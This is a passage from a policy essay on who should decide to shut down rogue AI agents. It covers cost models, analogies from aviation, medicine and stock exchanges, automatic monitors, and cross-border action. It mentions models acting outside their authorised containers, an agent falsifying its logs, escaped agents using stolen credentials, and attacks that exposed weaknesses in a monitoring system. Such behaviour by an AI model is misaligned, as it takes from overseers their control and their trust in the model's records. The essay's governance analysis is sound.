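The owner's claim to decide also weakens as the decision affects more outsiders. They may be harmed if the system keeps running, like the hospitals in the Brown University example, or if it stops, like No-IP's customers.

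A host can restore a suspended account in minutes, so suspending one by mistake usually does limited damage. Other shutdowns are themselves dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, and other systems may still carry out instructions it has already sent.

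The owner can often shut down an AI system faster than a public body can. An agent can copy a database in minutes, while an official would probably need hours to read the evidence and sign an order.

Whoever decides on a shutdown also needs the evidence, which the developer usually holds. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes how the Texas Democrat led dozens of members of Congress in asking both companies for information about their recent incidents, including the logs. Neither released the logs, and Anthropic also did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. The companies could refuse because the request was a letter, not a subpoena. An agency that could order a shutdown but not demand the logs would have to rely on the developer's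 account of whether a shutdown was necessary.

These criteria can conflict. In the July attack, OpenAI owned the system, held most of the logs and could act fastest, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Dividing the power can help. Perez describes a rule that California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Under it, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An AI law could similarly let outsiders demand an answer, leave the immediate decision with the owner, and let a public body overrule the owner.

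The table applies the criteria to the six rungs of the Brown University ladder.

| Rung | Whose system, and do they consent? | Outsiders who bear the outage | Can it be undone? | Speed needed | Who holds the evidence | Where the power should sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer's or deployer's own | Almost none | Nothing stops | Constant | Developer, deployer | Company, with a public right to inspect logs |
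| 2. Disconnecting an agent, cancelling credentials | Usually the company's own, or a customer's under contract | Few | Usually within minutes | Minutes | Developer, host, victim | Company or host first, with a public power to compel |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer's own, but it may refuse | Possibly every user | Yes, though users lose work meanwhile | Minutes to hours | Mainly the developer | Developer first, then an agency, with prompt court review |
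| 4. Facility shutdown | Operator's building, customers' machines | Other tenants | Mostly | Hours | Split between operator, customer and victims | Operator for one customer's racks, public order for an unwilling operator |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Carriers' networks, without consent | Everyone who relies on those connections | Mostly | Hours | Split between carriers, victims and investigators | Public body, with a judge's approval |
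| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility's network, without the customer's consent | Tenants and perhaps other electricity users | Yes, but some damage may last | Slow in any case | Investigators and grid operators | Public body, at a senior level |

The rungs are a rough guide, because the same step can affect very different numbers of people. Turning off OpenAI's main model in July interrupted no customers, but turning off a popular commercial model, which is on the same rung, could disrupt thousands of businesses. The order against Fable 5 gave the developer and the agency roughly the right roles for that rung, but it lacked the prompt court review.

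Gruetzemacher also recommends approval from progressively higher levels of authority as containment measures become more severe.

### Why developers wait too long and agencies may act too soon

A simple model shows how a developer and a public body can make opposite mistakes from the same facts. Suppose a system is rogue with probability p, and that a rogue system left running does harm H. If the system is stopped, the developer loses revenue R and users suffer a loss U, whether or not it was rogue. The expected harm from leaving it on is pH, so stopping it is right when pH exceeds R + U.

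In an invented example, H is $50 million, R is $2 million and U is $3 million. If p is 20%, the expected harm is $10 million, which is more than the $5 million cost of stopping, so the system should stop. But a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm compares $1 million in expected harm with $2 million in lost revenue and keeps the system running.

If p is 5%, the expected harm is $2.5 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of stopping, so the system should stay on. An agency that counts only a fifth of the outage costs compares $2.5 million with $1 million and turns the system off.

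| Who decides | Harm it counts | Outage costs it counts | Stops the system if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Developer | $5 million | $2 million | 40% |
| Agency | $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

Letting the agency overrule the developer therefore helps if p is between 10% and 40%, and does harm if p is between 2% and 10%. The agency might be too cautious because a missed disaster would end careers there, while a needless outage would mostly inconvenience the developer's customers. But a government that uses the model itself, or wants its developer to beat foreign competitors, might wait as long as the developer would.

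Making the developer pay for all the harm would not fix the problem by itself. A developer that still ignored its users' losses would stop the system at 4%, which is too soon. It would stop at 10% only if it paid for exactly two-fifths of the harm, and no legislature could work out the right share for every system in advance.

A short pause does more to bring the two sides into agreement. Suppose the outage costs above are for a full day, and an hour's pause is enough to find out whether the system is rogue. The hour costs about $0.2 million. If the risk is 5%, the pause has a 5% chance of replacing $50 million of harm with a $5 million outage, which makes it worth $2.25 million. Even the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would agree to the pause, because its share of the cost is about $0.08 million and its expected benefit is $0.15 million. Longer shutdowns would cause more disagreement,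 so outside review matters more for them. An hour may be too short if the agent has falsified its logs.

The model treats p as known, which it rarely is when an alarm goes off. The developer usually has the better estimate because it has the logs. Even an agency that weighed everyone's losses properly would make many mistakes if it had to guess p.

### Could the state hire someone else to decide?

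A government that holds the power could still pay a private firm to use it. No contract with the firm can cover every situation. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that whether contracting out a public service lowers its quality depends on what the contract leaves out.

In their model, a contractor that controls its own operation can cut costs without asking the government and keeps the whole saving. If it finds a way to improve the service, it has to negotiate a higher price and gets half of the benefit. A public employee needs approval for either change and earns less from both, since the government could carry out part of the idea without that employee. Contractors therefore have a stronger incentive than public employees to improve the service, but also too strong an incentive to cut costs.

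Suppose a government hires a firm to decide at night whether to shut down agents on other people's machines. The firm could save $400,000 a year by replacing experienced staff with trainees, but would first have to spend $200,000 on reorganising the work. The trainees' mistakes would cost hospitals and other bystanders $300,000. The contract requires only that somebody answer within 15 minutes, so the firm can make the change. It would gain $200,000 in the first year, while society as a whole would lose $100,000. A public manager would have no reason to spend $200,000 on the same change, because they would get at most half of the $100,000 left after subtracting the cost of the mistakes from the saving.

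The firm does better at developing new methods. Suppose a tool for tracing agents would be worth $1 million and cost $300,000 to develop. The firm would get half the benefit, or $500,000, and would build it. If the government could obtain 60% of the benefit without the employee who had the idea, the employee would get half of the remaining 40%, or $200,000, and would not build it.

Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, although they acknowledge that a contractor could, for example, fail to train prison guards. The damage from one missed alert could easily exceed a responder's annual wage bill, so the case for public provision may be stronger here than in their model. Competition between contractors usually weakens that case, but few firms could do this work.

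A public body should contract out the work of tracing rogue agents and preserving evidence, where new methods are valuable and an examiner can test the results. An official should decide whether to override an unwilling owner, because that depends on judgement that a contract can't specify. The licensed responders proposed earlier would fit this arrangement, since an official would approve each override.

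### How aviation, medicine and stock exchanges divide the job

In aviation, a captain can refuse to take off and an airline can ground its own aircraft without anyone's permission. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 on January 5, 2024, the airline grounded all 65 of its MAX 9s that night. It returned 18 to service the next day after inspecting them, then withdrew them again when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 of the planes. The airline acted sooner, but the FAA set a common standard that all the grounded planes had to meet before returning to service.

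Regulators can also be slow. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the model the next day and Europe's followed a day later. The FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it, then changed its mind on March 13. Other countries didn't have to wait for the FAA because each could close its own airspace to the plane. Several public bodies held the same power, which limited the damage from one body's delay.

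Even a clear duty to stop may not be enough. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the plane is coming in too fast. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that they do so only about 3% of the time.

In medicine, the manufacturer usually acts first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally can't order a recall of ordinary medicines, although it can ask the company for one or go to court to seize the product. It has more power over medical devices. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it, offer the company a hearing and then require a recall.

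Philips began recalling millions of breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and release particles. FDA inspectors later found emails from 2015 about problems with the foam. In March 2022, the agency ordered Philips to do more to notify patients, many of whom probably still didn't know about the recall. The company had evidence that the regulator lacked, which is a good reason to let it act first but doesn't ensure that it will. The comparison supports a legal duty to report problems at least as much as it supports giving a regulator the power to order recalls.

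Stock trading is closer to AI in speed. On the morning of August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth started running by mistake. The firm's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

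Knight owned the system, had the right to turn it off and bore most of the loss. The error-cost model would therefore predict a quick stop, but the staff didn't know what was wrong and had no adequate procedure for finding out. Public power was of little use in those 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had required firms like Knight to have controls against such errors, and fined it $12 million the following year for not having them.

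Exchanges also have automatic halts. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading pauses across the market for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. Companies run the exchanges, but the SEC, a public regulator, approves the rules for these pauses. The pauses respond to falling prices rather than to a fault at one firm, so they could not have replaced Knight's own off switch. Some exchanges have since introduced controls that block a trading firm's orders once the firm exceeds a preset limit.

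| Field | Who acts first | Who can compel | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Captain or airline | National aviation regulator | Applies to its own airlines and airspace |
| Ordinary medicines | Manufacturer | Usually a court, at the FDA's request | FDA generally can't order a recall itself |
| Medical devices | Manufacturer | FDA | Serious danger, and a hearing before a required recall |
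| Stock trading | Trading firm, or an automatic halt | Exchange or SEC | SEC can suspend a single stock for up to ten trading days |

In all of these fields, the operator has to act first, but none relies on the operator alone. AI agents need fast controls like an exchange's and reporting duties like a device maker's. They also need a common standard for restarting, similar to aviation's, since the same flawed model may be running at hundreds of companies.

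### What companies and courts can each contribute

The case for company control is strongest before anything has gone wrong. In IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues that companies deploying agents should take responsibility for them rather than leave that to the developer. He wants boards to approve a statement of what each agent may decide and when it must refer a decision to a person, with a kill switch as a last resort. Such limits could prevent many incidents with less disruption than a shutdown and give responders a baseline for judging the agent's behaviour. But they protect people outside the company only if the company enforces them.

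The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. A single national standard might suit OpenAI commercially, but its request makes it harder for other large developers to argue that binding outside checks would be unworkable.

An agency can act against a company's interests, which the company itself can't be trusted to do, and can compare several companies' records. Perez's survey of older laws shows that legislators have disagreed about how much power an agency should have to shut something down without a judge's approval. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Labor Secretary must first get an order from a federal court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator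 can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court first isn't practicable. European countries must prohibit a hazardous plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

A court can check the biases of both the company and the agency, because a judge neither profits from the model nor takes the blame for a disaster. But courts are slow, and a judge who hears only from the agency may learn little about the users. For urgent cases, the agency could issue an order that expires after three days unless a judge extends it, after giving the company and affected users a chance to speak. Network or grid disconnection should normally need a judge's approval first, because the outage could do serious harm within those three days.

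Private responders acting under public orders could provide skilled people the agency lacks. But their licence should cover only narrow, reversible steps, because a hospital that loses a weekend of operations can't get it back through later review.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants software to make some of these decisions. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports on the company's reply to Congress. OpenAI sent the letter to Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, on September 2, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In August, OpenAI had described its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, its 30-minute rule relies on people to pause the activity.

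An automatic system could act in seconds without waking anyone up. Whether it should depends on how often it is wrong and how much it shuts down. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 agents a day, of which ten are rogue. It catches half of the rogue agents and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless ones. It would then stop five rogue agents and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the agents it flagged would be rogue. Pausing a single agent for an hour on those odds would do very little harm. Shutting down a whole model would usually be a mistake, since the threshold in the earlier example was 10%.

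Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, because disconnecting the agents from each other may be enough to end the problem. If an AI system is actively resisting control, he recommends deliberate steps that stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures because a false alarm could be catastrophic, but he allows a possible exception when a system has left people unable to order the shutdown themselves.

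The shutdown mechanism could also become a target. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they discovered it only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had patched.

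Gruetzemacher proposes that the mechanism disconnect the AI system if the mechanism itself is compromised. This is sensible for an experiment but could be dangerous if a hospital relies on the agent and has no backup. He also suggests restarting a stopped system in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check for remaining threats.

Automatic shutdown also works only where monitoring is switched on. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning, but not in the tests that led to the July attack. The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.

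Companies should run these mechanisms, since they have the necessary access and can improve them quickly. A public body should set minimum standards for when they trigger, much as the SEC approves trading halts. The back-checks proposed earlier should also cover activity that raised no alert. Without these standards and checks, a developer could make its monitor less sensitive whenever the interruptions became expensive.

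### Could a public body do this well?

Governments currently lack much of the necessary expertise. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that technical knowledge is concentrated in a handful of companies, but that those companies lack the national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage risks to the country. It recommends funding the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a central source of technical advice, running exercises with companies and reviewing incidents.

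To judge whether a model should be shut down, an agency needs people who can read the logs and question the developer's explanation, but it doesn't need to be able to train a leading model itself. Borrowing all of those people from developers would be risky. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees.

Officials will almost never be as fast as a company watching its own system, so the company should have the first chance to act. Officials can avoid unnecessary delay by keeping technical staff and a lawyer on call and practising with the companies that would receive their orders. Perez describes how, after the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within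 about two minutes. One rescue proves little about the campaign, but it illustrates why people need to know about a switch before an emergency.

Abuse is a more serious objection because the government can use a shutdown order to ruin a company that has annoyed it. The Fable 5 dispute showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge the motives of officials who withhold their evidence. A public body should have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, as under the FRONTIER Act. It should also publish as much of the evidence as it safely can, and should not be able to use the order to obtain unrelated concessions. These requirements can't guarantee honesty, but they would give a judge stated reasons and evidence to test.

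A company could also abuse the power to shut down AI systems by stopping a competitor's agent or leaving a profitable rogue agent running. A public body is preferable only if others can hold it to account, including the customers who would have no appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act.

### When the agent is in another country

Suppose an agent on a server in Germany is breaking into a hospital in Ohio. The hospital can secure its own systems. It should also contact the German host directly, which in the phishing studies often worked faster than going through foreign authorities. If the host agrees to suspend the agent, no government has to give an order.

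If the host refuses to shut down a machine in Germany, American officials have no general authority to switch it off. They would have to give their evidence to German officials, who could act under German law. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to keep a contact point open at all hours, but its emergency procedures deal mainly with preserving evidence, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

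Gruetzemacher suggests that governments agree beforehand on how to shut down systems in several countries at once. Such an agreement could specify what evidence a request must contain, who answers it at night and how long a temporary suspension may last. Officials in the country where the machine is located would still make the decision, but they would not have to work out the procedure during the incident. Somani and colleagues also call for developers, government departments and AI security institutes to coordinate better across borders.

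CNAS wants the United States to discuss real-time incident response with adversaries as well as allies. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments including the Soviet Union and the United States adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It gave neighbours a better chance of protecting themselves, though it didn't let them shut down another country's reactor. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to share the addresses and stolen credentials that an escaped agent was using, without handing over the model or its weights.

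Until such arrangements exist, a government can protect its own networks while it waits for help. American officials could ask carriers to block traffic from the German server and warn other hospitals about it. If a carrier refused, they might need a court order. Blocking the server would leave the agent running and able to attack people elsewhere, and it might soon reach the hospital again from a different address.
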